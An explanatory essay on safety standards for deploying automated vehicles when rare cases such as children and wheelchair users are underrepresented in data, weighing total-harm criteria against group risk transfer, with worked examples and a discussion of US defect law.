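# Deploying automated vehicles when rare cases are underrepresented: safety standards for infrequent, critical events

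## How automated cars are tested and why rare cases are hard to count

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a car without human supervision. With driver assistance, such as lane keeping, a person has to watch the road and take over when the software fails. nuTonomy, which later became Motional, opened the first self-driving taxi service as a pilot in Singapore in 2016, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now carry passengers on ordinary city streets.

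Most driving is routine, so an automated driving system (ADS) gets a lot of practice at it. It gets less practice at rare cases, which are objects, people, behaviours or conditions that cars meet so seldom that training and test data contain few examples of them. A car can crash less often than human drivers overall and still handle some of these cases badly. Whether such a car should be allowed on public roads is partly an ethical question, but it also depends on how the cars work and how developers test them.

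### From sensors to steering

An ADS works as a chain of stages, starting with sensors. The cars that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset widely used in research, carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns the sensor signals into a description of nearby objects and road users. It draws a box around each one, assigns it a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and estimates its position, size, heading and speed. Tracking links the boxes over time, so that the system treats a pedestrian at the kerb as the same one it detected half a second earlier. Prediction estimates where each road user will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer systems use a single neural network trained to turn camera images into a path, but the network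 still has to do most of the same tasks.

An error early in the chain affects everything after it. Perception software can miss an object altogether. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, showed such software missing a cyclist, a person in front of a dark vehicle and a person next to a light pole. People and light poles are common, but the software missed the two people because of where they stood.

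A perception system can also detect an object too late. Some trackers need several past sensor readings before they can start following an object, so the nuScenes tracking test measures the delay before an object is first detected. It also measures the longest time the tracker loses the object. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres during each second of delay.

Perception software can also assign an object to the wrong class. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. Software trained on images in which only road signs are yellow may classify a person in a yellow raincoat as a sign, and so fail to predict that the person could step off the kerb.

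How much an error matters depends on how long it lasts and how the car responds. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that one wrong label in one camera frame may be harmless, while a run of them can end in a crash. Since 2020, the nuScenes detection test has included a measure that accounts for the car's response. It compares the plan that planning software makes from the detector's output with the plan it makes from human labels. An error that leaves the plan unchanged has little effect on the score.

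### Testing and its vocabulary

Developers test an ADS in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The United Nations' new regulation on these systems calls for all three, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Testing on public roads exposes the system to real rare cases, but slowly, at high cost and with some danger to bystanders. Tracks are safer, and simulators are cheap enough to run at enormous scale, but Koopman objected in 2018 that both test only what somebody has thought of.

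A test result applies to a particular operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the ADS. If the ODD excludes snow, the makers don't need to show that the car is safe in snow. Within the ODD, risk depends on exposure (how often a vehicle or fleet meets a given situation or group), the chance that the system then fails, and severity (how bad the harm would be). A plastic bag on the road combines high exposure with low severity, while a person lying in the road combines low exposure with high severity.

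The miss rate is the share of road users or objects present that perception fails to detect. It means little without knowing whether it counts images or encounters. Suppose a car takes ten images of each pedestrian as it approaches, and perception misses the pedestrian in 10% of all images. If the misses are random, the chance of missing one person in all ten images is one in ten billion. But if the software misses the same one in ten pedestrians in every image because of what they are wearing, the miss rate per encounter is also 10%.

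A slice is a named subset of the data, such as children at night, whose results developers report separately. Public leaderboards have not encouraged this kind of reporting. KITTI, an influential dataset from 2012, ranked methods separately by class and difficulty, but most papers then compared results only on cars of medium difficulty. Fong and colleagues criticise this practice and explain that nuScenes, by contrast, used a single score that averages over classes. Finer breakdowns exist, but the default view omits them. In both cases, a method can rank first without anyone checking how well it performs on a small group.

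Developers gather their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. A draft of the UN rules calls for claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Developers have to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable by society's standards. This is a weaker demand than freedom from all risk. Some risk always remains after every safety measure is in place, and this is called residual risk.

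Rare cases are hard to address within this framework. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards concentrate on reducing risk from specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles with a human in charge. Nobody can write a measure against a hazard that nobody has identified, and a driverless car has no driver to improvise when one appears.

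### Four things that people call "rare"

Engineers often use the term "edge case" for anything unusual that an ADS handles badly. The word covers at least four different problems.

A rare object is one that few drivers ever see. Koopman's example is a stop sign he has seen at naval air stations that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters.

A rare behaviour is an unusual action by a familiar kind of road user. Students who sprint from a bus across a busy road minutes before a lecture are ordinary pedestrians, but a model of ordinary pedestrians will predict their actions poorly.

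A rare combination consists of ordinary parts arranged in an unusual way. One example involves a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around.

Road works contain many such combinations, and they cause problems even when perception works. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt work zones from 17 American cities in simulation and tested five planning programs in them. The programs received the positions of all road users directly, so perception could not be at fault. Three planners that relied wholly on machine learning scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. The best of the five, a learned planner with a rule-based safety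 check, scored 58. Work zones often require a car to leave the mapped centre of its lane, which it should follow nearly everywhere else.

Finally, a group that is common in the world, such as children, can be scarce in the data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, had annotators label about 90,000 people in six public driving datasets. On average about 1% were children, with a range from 0.3% to 2.7%. The method may explain some of the shortfall, because the researchers kept only people who appeared large enough in the image to judge, which probably removed more children than adults, and annotators chose "child" only when they were sure. But even if every person of unknown age had been a child, children would have made up no more than 9% of the people in any of the six datasets.

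Wheelchair users made up at most 0.09% of the people in each dataset, and two of the datasets contained none. *WHO Launches New Wheelchair Provision Guidelines* (Watanabe, 2023) reports a World Health Organization estimate that 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, need a wheelchair. That percentage is more than ten times the highest in the datasets, although needing a wheelchair is not the same as travelling in one along a city street.

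A data card for nuScenes, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists 208,240 labels for adult pedestrians but only 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchairs. One person can account for about 40 labels, because annotators labelled two moments per second in 20-second scenes. The 503 wheelchair labels could therefore come from little more than a dozen people.

The scoring also hides failures on the few rare cases in the data. For its detection and tracking challenges, *nuScenes* (Caesar, 2020) merged children, adults, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class. By the label counts, a detector that missed every child could still find 99% of the pedestrians. The paper put wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices such as scooters in an unscored "void" category, so missing them did not lower a detector's score.

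These percentages come from research datasets and don't describe commercial fleets. nuScenes holds under six hours of driving, while robotaxi companies train on far larger private logs. The percentages do show that how rare something is in the world can differ from how rare it is in the data. Something rare in the world can also be more common in the data, because developers can collect rare cases on purpose. For nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, developers chose about three quarters of the images because they were difficult for a detector, with particular attention to bicycles, bad weather and night. Deliberate collection helps the categories that developers decide to look for, but fewer than 1% of the people Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled in nuImages were children.

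Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. This definition suits engineers because the software fails for the same reason in every instance. For deployment, it still matters whether a case can be identified in advance. A developer can film more children and wheelchair users and report the miss rate for each group separately, but can't do this for a combination that nobody has thought of yet.

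### The long tail

A single event can perhaps be ignored if it is rare enough, but there are too many such events to ignore them all.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 different odd situations and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait an average of 10,000 years to meet any particular one. But together the situations occur 100,000 times in 100 million miles, or once every 1,000 miles, so the same driver would meet some odd situation about ten times a year, and it would nearly always be a new one. A very large set of different rare cases whose combined probability is not negligible is called a long tail, or heavy tail.

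Koopman's 2018 heavy-tail argument explains why developers can spend a very long time test-driving cars and fixing each failure they find without making the cars much safer. He imagined two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer who tests for a billion miles in each.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
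| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds that testing reveals | practically all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after every fix | no known surprises left | 1.01 million |

The developer does the same amount of testing and records the same number of surprises in both worlds. The fixes solve the problem in the first world, but 99,000 kinds of surprise remain in the second, where a billion miles of testing and fixes have made the car about 1% better. The developer could still tell the worlds apart, because the same surprises recur in the first and almost every surprise is new in the second.

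The argument assumes that each fix addresses only one kind of surprise. Progress is faster if training on one odd work zone also improves the handling of many others, and Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of them will help. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, argues more pessimistically that each rare problem differs in kind from the others, so patching one leaves the rest. A fix can also fail outright. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

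No one has shown that the real world looks like the right-hand column, either. Koopman's own slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Liu and Feng think the shape of the distribution is irrelevant, and that the harder problem is how little developers can learn about dangerous events from any dataset, which they call the "curse of rarity". On either view, developers will not find every rare case before a car goes into service. Koopman concludes that what matters is whether people are willing to accept the risk from the cases that remain, rather than whether developers find them all.

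### The question and four answers

An automated car could do less harm per mile than human drivers but handle some situation or group of road users badly, or have encountered them too rarely for anyone to know how well it handles them. Should its maker be allowed to put it on public roads? One answer is to deploy it as soon as it does less total harm than the human driving it replaces. Another is to refuse if the remaining harm is concentrated on one group. A third is to base the decision on a safety case rather than a single number. The last is to deploy the car with limits on where, when and how it drives, and relax them as evidence comes in.

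## The case for deploying once total harm falls

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, or about 3,000 a month. People who favour early deployment argue from such figures that if an ADS kills and injures fewer people than the driving it replaces, each month of delay leads to avoidable deaths. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, who then ran the American road safety regulator, asked how many lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect cars, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from the American research institute RAND. On this view, a weakness in rare cases counts against deployment only to the extent that it adds to total deaths and injuries.

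Engineers say an automated vehicle has a *positive risk balance* if it causes less total harm than human driving. An industry white paper that Koopman and Widen quote includes "fewer crashes on average compared to an average human driver" as part of this balance. The term usually means a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting injuries and perhaps property damage.

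In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, the philosophers Bhargava and Berkey go further and say that driving yourself becomes wrong if automated cars become as easy to get, as cheap and as useful as ordinary cars, and less dangerous to others. They argue that it is wrong to choose a way of travelling that puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury when an equally available alternative works about as well and costs about the same, and that this explains why drunk driving is wrong. They would count even a 5 or 10% difference in risk as significant when a large population bears it, and they would ban the sale of new ordinary cars.

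Their argument is conditional and covers cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, which excludes robotaxis confined to part of a city. They also compare the risk that cars pose to people outside them, so a car that protected its passengers very well but endangered pedestrians could lower total harm and still fail their test.

### Adding up the harm

The criterion is a sum over all the situations a car can meet:

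R = Σᵢ (eᵢ × fᵢ × sᵢ)

Here e is exposure to situation i over some distance, f is the failure rate (the share of encounters that end in a crash), and s is severity (the average harm per crash). Positive risk balance holds if R is lower for the ADS than for human drivers doing the same driving.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum treats a rare case. It covers 100 million miles and counts only deaths.

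| | Everyday conflicts | One rare case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000,000 | 100 | |
| Human crash rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | |
| ADS crash rate | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250 | |
| Deaths per crash | 0.01 | 0.5 | |
| Deaths with human drivers | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Deaths with the ADS | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the rare case, the ADS crashes four times as often as people do, but it causes 43% fewer deaths overall. It would keep passing the test until it crashed thirteen times as often as people do there.

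Once a fleet has driven far enough, dividing deaths by miles driven gives the overall death rate directly, without separate estimates for each kind of situation. That rate includes deaths in situations nobody has thought of, which is an advantage when there are too many rare situations to list.

The two sums need separate exposure figures, because an ADS changes which situations arise. A car that never speeds avoids some conflicts altogether, while one that leaves a long gap in front leads other drivers to cut in more often.

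A lower death rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap automated rides could increase driving and draw passengers away from safer public transport. If deaths per mile fell by 10% and people travelled 15% more miles by car, deaths would rise by 3.5%. The extra trips would have some value, but anyone who argues for deployment because it saves lives has to count the deaths those trips cause.

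### The German ethics commission's conditions

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission in 2016 to write rules for automated driving. Its 14 members, led by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, included law professors, a bishop, a consumer advocate and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. Under the second, licensing automated cars is "not justifiable unless" they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers.

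The word "unless" makes lower harm a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, and the same rule places the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. The third rule comes closer to a sufficient condition. If the balance of risks is "fundamentally positive", residual risks that technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep automated cars off the road. But the rule also requires official licensing and monitoring, and it allows only unavoidable risks. If a developer could make its cars detect more children by collecting more images of them, the risk of missing them is hard to call unavoidable.

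Under the sixth rule, introducing automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm. A summary on the website of iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, calls this an "ethical imperative" whenever the systems cause fewer accidents than people, a stronger claim than the commission made. The commission also opposed making automated cars compulsory solely for a general safety gain, which conflicts with Bhargava and Berkey's ban.

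Bhargava and Berkey cite the case for compulsory vaccination in support of their ban. The commission also used vaccination as an analogy, but to explain when a car's programmers may minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash. They may do so if this lowers the risk "to every single road user in equal measure", because everyone then benefits before anyone knows who will be hurt. The same reasoning would count against a car that lowered total harm by raising the risk to one group, though the passage isn't about licensing.

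### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate the harm caused by delaying automated cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran their model for 500 possible futures.

Kalra and Groves's (2017) *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* lets the user choose how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when and how widely people adopt automated cars, how those cars affect demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and how far existing cars can be upgraded. It then calculates deaths per year with and without automated cars.

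RAND illustrated the results with two scenarios. In the first, consumers can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. These cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, so about half a million more people die because of the wait.

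The pattern held across the other futures. Early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term, according to passages from the report in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

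A rough calculation shows that the extra half million lives saved by early release come mainly from starting adoption 20 years sooner. Suppose adoption rises in a straight line to 80% and stays there, and deaths without automated cars are the same every year. If that yearly number is set so that early release saves 1.1 million lives, late release saves about 570,000, close to RAND's figure. About 70% of the difference arises after 2040, when the cars in both futures are equally safe. The lives saved by the first cars, which are only slightly safer than human drivers, are a small part of the difference.

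That head start looks smaller now. RAND modelled consumers gradually replacing their own cars, but driverless cars first reached the public as taxis, and a taxi company can add cars as fast as it can build them and get permission to run them. If the nearly perfect cars of 2040 took 10 years to reach 80% of miles instead of 30, the same rough calculation gives about 160,000 additional deaths from waiting, less than a third of the original gap.

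Later work also questioned how much safer the cars would become. RAND's article repeated the common claim that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, which suggests that removing the human would prevent most of them. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, from the American insurers' road safety institute (IIHS), attributes only 23% of crashes to sensing and perceiving errors alone, and another 10% to incapacitated drivers. The other two thirds might still happen unless developers also program the cars to avoid mistakes in prediction, decision-making and control. RAND's 90% improvement is therefore possible, but eliminating drunk and distracted driving doesn't guarantee it.

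RAND's numbers are best read as results of assumptions made in 2017, some of which researchers can now replace with crash records from driverless fleets.

### Which human driver?

"Safer than a human" can mean several things, and the choice can decide whether a car passes.

The average driver is the easiest baseline to beat, because the average crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. In another invented example, impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of the miles and cause 30% of the crashes. If the average crash rate is 100, everyone else's rate is about 74. A car that is 10% safer than average has a rate of 90, which meets RAND's lowest threshold but is about 22% higher than the rate for sober, attentive drivers.

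A competent and careful driver is an even stricter benchmark, since this driver is skilled as well as sober and attentive. Crash statistics don't record who was careful, so developers and regulators have to estimate how such a driver would perform.

The comparison also has to cover the same kind of driving. Koopman objects to comparing a new robotaxi that has modern safety equipment and drives on good roads in mild weather to a population that includes teenage drivers and 20-year-old cars in snow. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and a later EU regulation (2022) both take human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties that baseline to the conditions the system is designed for (its ODD).

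Waymo has used a modelled driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict") as one of its benchmarks. NIEON represents a sober person who is already looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which another road user starts a conflict and the ADS has to respond. Waymo compares how well the ADS and NIEON avoid collisions, and separately how well they avoid collisions that cause injury.

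Waymo sets the difficulty of this test by choosing the model's response time. A quicker model brakes earlier and avoids more crashes, so it is harder to match. At 30 miles an hour, responding a quarter of a second sooner means braking more than three metres earlier. Waymo gives the model a shorter built-in delay when it responds to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than when it responds to vehicles, so the test is stricter where people have less protection.

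Koopman criticises NIEON for responding only once a conflict is visible. A good driver slows down near a crowd of children before any of them steps into the road. A car could therefore match NIEON in every test and still approach the crowd too fast. Slowing down early matters in rare cases because it gives a car time to deal with behaviour it failed to predict.

If the reason for deploying is that delay causes deaths, an automated vehicle should be compared with whoever would otherwise be driving. A robotaxi that drives only moderately well still saves lives when it replaces a drunk person's drive home from a bar, but it has to do better if it replaces a professional taxi driver. Stricter benchmarks need another justification, such as the view that a company selling rides owes the public more care than the average motorist shows, or the need for a margin in case the company's estimates are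 wrong.

Waymo (2025) calls the absence of unreasonable risk the current definition of safety in both industry and regulation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's decision to release a system as an assessment of the residual risk of each new deployment, so Waymo's own case doesn't rest on a single comparison with people.

### Can anyone forecast the total?

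Positive risk balance is a prediction that someone has to make before the cars have driven many miles. Deaths are too rare to test it quickly. In the example above, human drivers would cause an average of about 0.1 deaths in a trial of 10 million miles, and the ADS would cause 0.06. Either way, the trial would most likely end without a death, with a probability of 90% for the human drivers and 94% for the ADS.

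Koopman wrote in 2026 that no company yet had enough data to draw a statistically credible conclusion about death rates. He added that past results become a weaker guide each time a company changes its software or equipment, or moves into a new area. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that no accepted way existed to tell whether a particular car had reached a given level of safety.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that waiting also has risks. Suppose a regulator thinks a car is equally likely to be 30% safer than human drivers or 10% more dangerous. Deploying it would then reduce expected deaths by 10%, and insisting on proof first means accepting the higher expected number until the proof is available. Injury crashes are also much more common than deaths, so regulators can use them to judge sooner whether the car is safer than human drivers.

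This is a good reply if the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, but there are reasons to doubt that. The company making the forecast usually wants to deploy. A forecast built from known situations also leaves out the harm from unknown ones, which makes the car look safer than it is. Data on injury crashes doesn't fully solve the problem, because a car can have few ordinary crashes and still do badly in a rare situation that is usually fatal.

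A developer can allow for this by aiming well below the human crash rate. But a larger margin means a longer wait, and RAND argued that waiting would lead to more deaths. Anyone who accepts the need for a margin no longer supports deploying as soon as expected total harm falls.

### Does early release speed up learning?

RAND's article gave a second reason for early release, which is that cars gain experience on the road. Machine learning improves with exposure to different roads and weather, and small test fleets with safety drivers get that exposure slowly. *The Enemy of Good* calls it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment.

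However, the model doesn't test whether deployment makes cars learn faster. Its users enter the rate of improvement themselves, so the 1.1 million lives saved are not evidence for that claim. Koopman's heavy-tail argument, that fixing one surprise at a time may barely help, is a reason to doubt it. Developers can also learn from simulation, supervised driving and deliberate collection of rare cases, none of which requires selling the car.

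Still, rare situations are hard to learn about without a large fleet. If a situation arises once every 100 million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a year will encounter it about once a century. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year will encounter it about ten times a year, and its developer can at least study what happened.

The rough calculation suggests that RAND's result depends less on how fast the cars improve than on whether they improve at all. If the cars released in 2020 took until 2040 to become 90% safer, instead of 2035, early release would save about 25,000 fewer lives out of 1.1 million. If they stayed 10% safer than people, early release would save about 130,000 lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 from waiting for nearly perfect cars. If the cars never improved, early release would save more lives than waiting only if they were at least 45% safer than people.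 So the case for releasing a slightly safer car depends on large later improvements that also reach the cars already on the road.

The German commission's eighteenth rule allows systems that learn while driving if they improve safety, but they must meet the safety requirements before deployment. Developers therefore cannot use later improvements to excuse a car that was unsafe at release.

Early release could also slow learning down. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe automated car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths in the long run than any other outcome. She therefore didn't recommend releasing cars the moment they beat the average driver. She thought the right point was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

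## The case that a small error rate on one group can rule a system out

Someone can accept a forecast that automated cars will save lives and still object to who gets hurt. On this view, if a car fails to detect people in one group so often that they are in more danger than they were with human drivers, it should stay off public roads until its maker fixes the problem, even if it harms fewer people in total.

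### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet encounters pedestrians 10 million times a year, and 50,000 of those encounters involve wheelchair users. The system misses the pedestrian in 0.2% of encounters with wheelchair users and 0.01% of all other encounters, while human drivers miss 0.02% in both groups.

| | Encounters | Human misses | System misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 50,000 | 10 | 100 |
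| Everyone else | 9,950,000 | 1,990 | 995 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,095 |

The system cuts total misses by 45%. It halves the number for most pedestrians but multiplies the number for wheelchair users by ten.

Most misses do no harm, because the person waits or the car is heading elsewhere. If one miss in 50 led to an injury, whether a human or the automated system was driving, total injuries would fall from 40 a year to about 22, but injuries to wheelchair users would rise from one every five years to two a year.

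### The argument step by step

An average can hide differences between groups. Wheelchair users account for only one encounter in 200, so the system would miss fewer people overall than human drivers do until it missed about 2% of wheelchair users, which is 100 times the human rate. A developer who cares only about the total also has little reason to work on the problem, because missing a tenth fewer of everyone else would reduce the total about as much as never missing a wheelchair user again.

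A small error rate does a lot of harm in a large fleet. A car that meets 20 wheelchair users a year and detects 99.8% of them will miss one about every 25 years. A fleet of 2,500 such cars will miss 100 a year.

The cars in a fleet also run the same software, so they make the same mistakes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that using one computer driver everywhere means a whole fleet can fail together as well as learn together. If the system always misses the same one wheelchair user in 500, perhaps because that person has an unusual chair, every car in the fleet is a danger to that person. Human drivers overlook people for many different reasons, such as glare, tiredness or a phone, so a second driver would probably see someone the first had overlooked.

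Finally, the people at risk didn't agree to it and may get nothing in return. Unlike a passenger, who chooses to ride and gets a trip, a wheelchair user crossing the street has made no such choice, and in this example the street becomes more dangerous for them while it becomes safer for other pedestrians. They might still benefit as passengers, but only if the cars can carry their wheelchairs. Koopman and Widen cite a related rule from the German ethics commission that a car must not shift harm in a crash onto people who don't directly benefit from automation. That rule covers deliberate choices during a crash, and a detection failure isn't deliberate, but a developer who has measured the failure and releases the car anyway has knowingly accepted the risk on other people's behalf.

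If these steps are right, a lower death toll isn't enough to justify deployment. Koopman supports this with a thought experiment in which every American car becomes automated and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all the victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. In a milder version, passengers stop dying but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level of 7,522, so the total still falls to about 22,600.

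Koopman doesn't expect either outcome. The first case shows that most people care about more than the total, but it combines several things they might object to. The victims are children, the cars run red lights, and more children die than before. A reader could find that outcome intolerable because the cars break the law and still accept the wheelchair example, where no car breaks a traffic law.

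Koopman and Widen use the term *risk transfer* for a rise in one group's risk while total harm falls. They also apply it across time, since early deployment can put today's road users at greater risk in the hope of protecting future ones. Risk transfer differs from *risk concentration*, in which one group suffers a disproportionate share of the harm, whether total harm rises or falls. Suppose a system missed 10 wheelchair users a year, the same number as human drivers, and 10 other pedestrians, far fewer than human drivers do. Wheelchair users would account for half of all misses, but neither group would be at greater risk than before.

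### How often is often enough?

Now suppose that only 500 of the 10 million encounters involve wheelchair users, and keep all the miss rates the same.

| | 50,000 encounters | 500 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users missed by human drivers per year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Wheelchair users missed by the system per year | 100 | 1 |
| Increase in risk per encounter | tenfold | tenfold |
| Total system misses per year | 1,095 | about 1,001 |

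An absolute test counts the people harmed. A limit of 20 missed wheelchair users a year would rule out the first system and allow the second. A relative test checks whether the group is worse off than it was with human drivers, and both systems fail it by the same factor of ten.

A system can also fail the absolute test but pass the relative one. If human drivers already missed 0.2% of wheelchair users, the first system would still miss 100 a year and fail the absolute test. It would pass the relative test because it would leave wheelchair users no worse off.

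The absolute test gives small groups less protection. In both versions of the example, a wheelchair user faces a one-in-500 chance of a miss at each encounter, but the smaller group produces too few misses to reach the limit. If there were only 500 encounters with wheelchair users, the system could miss them every time and still total about 1,500 misses, well below the human total of 2,000.

The relative test has the opposite weakness, because it gives the same weight to a rise from one in a billion to ten in a billion as to a rise from one in 5,000 to one in 500. It is also hard to apply to a small group. A system that misses an average of one wheelchair user a year would miss none in about 37% of years, and nobody looking at the record for one of those years would see a problem.

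The argument for refusing permission is therefore strongest when the system fails both tests, as it does with 50,000 encounters. With 500 encounters, a wheelchair user has just as much reason to complain about each one, but a ban would prevent less harm.

### Koopman and Widen's conditions

Koopman and Widen think that lower total harm is necessary but not sufficient. They give six conditions for acceptable safety:

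- The car does at least as well as human drivers on total harm, in comparable conditions and with comparable safety equipment.
- It transfers as little risk as possible between groups, with no net transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable ones.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it is good at avoiding crashes that other road users' mistakes could cause.
- It conforms to the industry's own consensus safety standards.
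- Each of its behaviours, taken separately, is free from unreasonable risk or has a risk as low as reasonably practicable, which is the usual British standard.
- Its makers deal with ethical and equity concerns, including transparency and accountability, and don't use a human driver as a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for the technology's failures.

The requirement for comparable equipment addresses what Koopman and Widen call a *risk subsidy*. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking. The computer driver could still be worse than a person driving the same car, and the overall death rate wouldn't show it. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driving automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

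The negligence condition follows from how courts treat people. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't use a good record as a defence. Koopman and Widen argue that even saving 1,000 lives does not excuse one homicide.

The groups of concern for risk transfer include children, older people, road workers, cyclists, people with limited mobility, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. The Law Commissions in Britain have also recommended against transferring risk to vulnerable groups.

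In his later essay, Koopman prefers to handle these concerns with a set of minimum requirements, each of which the car has to meet. He borrows the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". Koopman rejects combining the concerns into a single score, even one that counts a pedestrian's death as, say, twice as bad as a passenger's, because a big enough gain for passengers would still outweigh any loss to pedestrians. The car doesn't have to be perfect, and once it meets every requirement, he sees no reason to hold it back.

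Much of this case rests on what the public will accept. Koopman and Widen repeatedly warn that people will reject cars that shift risk onto vulnerable groups, regardless of the total risk. The prediction may be accurate, and it gives companies a practical reason to care about who bears the risk, but it doesn't show that the public would be right. People could also reject a car that was safer for every group after one widely publicised crash, or ignore a serious danger to a group they seldom think about.

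### American defect law

American law already requires companies to fix some dangerous faults, however safe their cars are overall. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers must notify owners of safety defects, and since 1974 they have also had to repair most of them for free. Koopman and Widen note that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the law, has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk when deciding whether a fault must be fixed.

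The meaning of "defect" comes largely from *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on wheels that had broken. General Motors had installed 810,000 of the wheels on about 200,000 pickup trucks. The government submitted statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have brought the number to 1,503. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the wheels. General Motors argued that owners had caused the failures by overloading their trucks.

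The court ruled that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. A footnote defines a "significant" number as "non-de minimus" [sic], or more than trivial. It doesn't have to be a large percentage of the parts sold. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. The government didn't have to show that the trucks crashed more often than other trucks.

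The government won only in part, because the court overturned the judgment against General Motors and sent the case back to let the company try to prove that extreme, unforeseeable overloading had broken the wheels. The government also has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury, but nobody disputed that risk in this case.

In non-binding guidance on applying this law to self-driving vehicles, NHTSA (2016) treats software as vehicle equipment. A defect generally creates an unreasonable risk if it is likely to lead to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, and if the hazard is serious enough, even a very small number can qualify. If engineers know what causes a software hazard, NHTSA considers the hazard a defect even before anything has gone wrong on the road.

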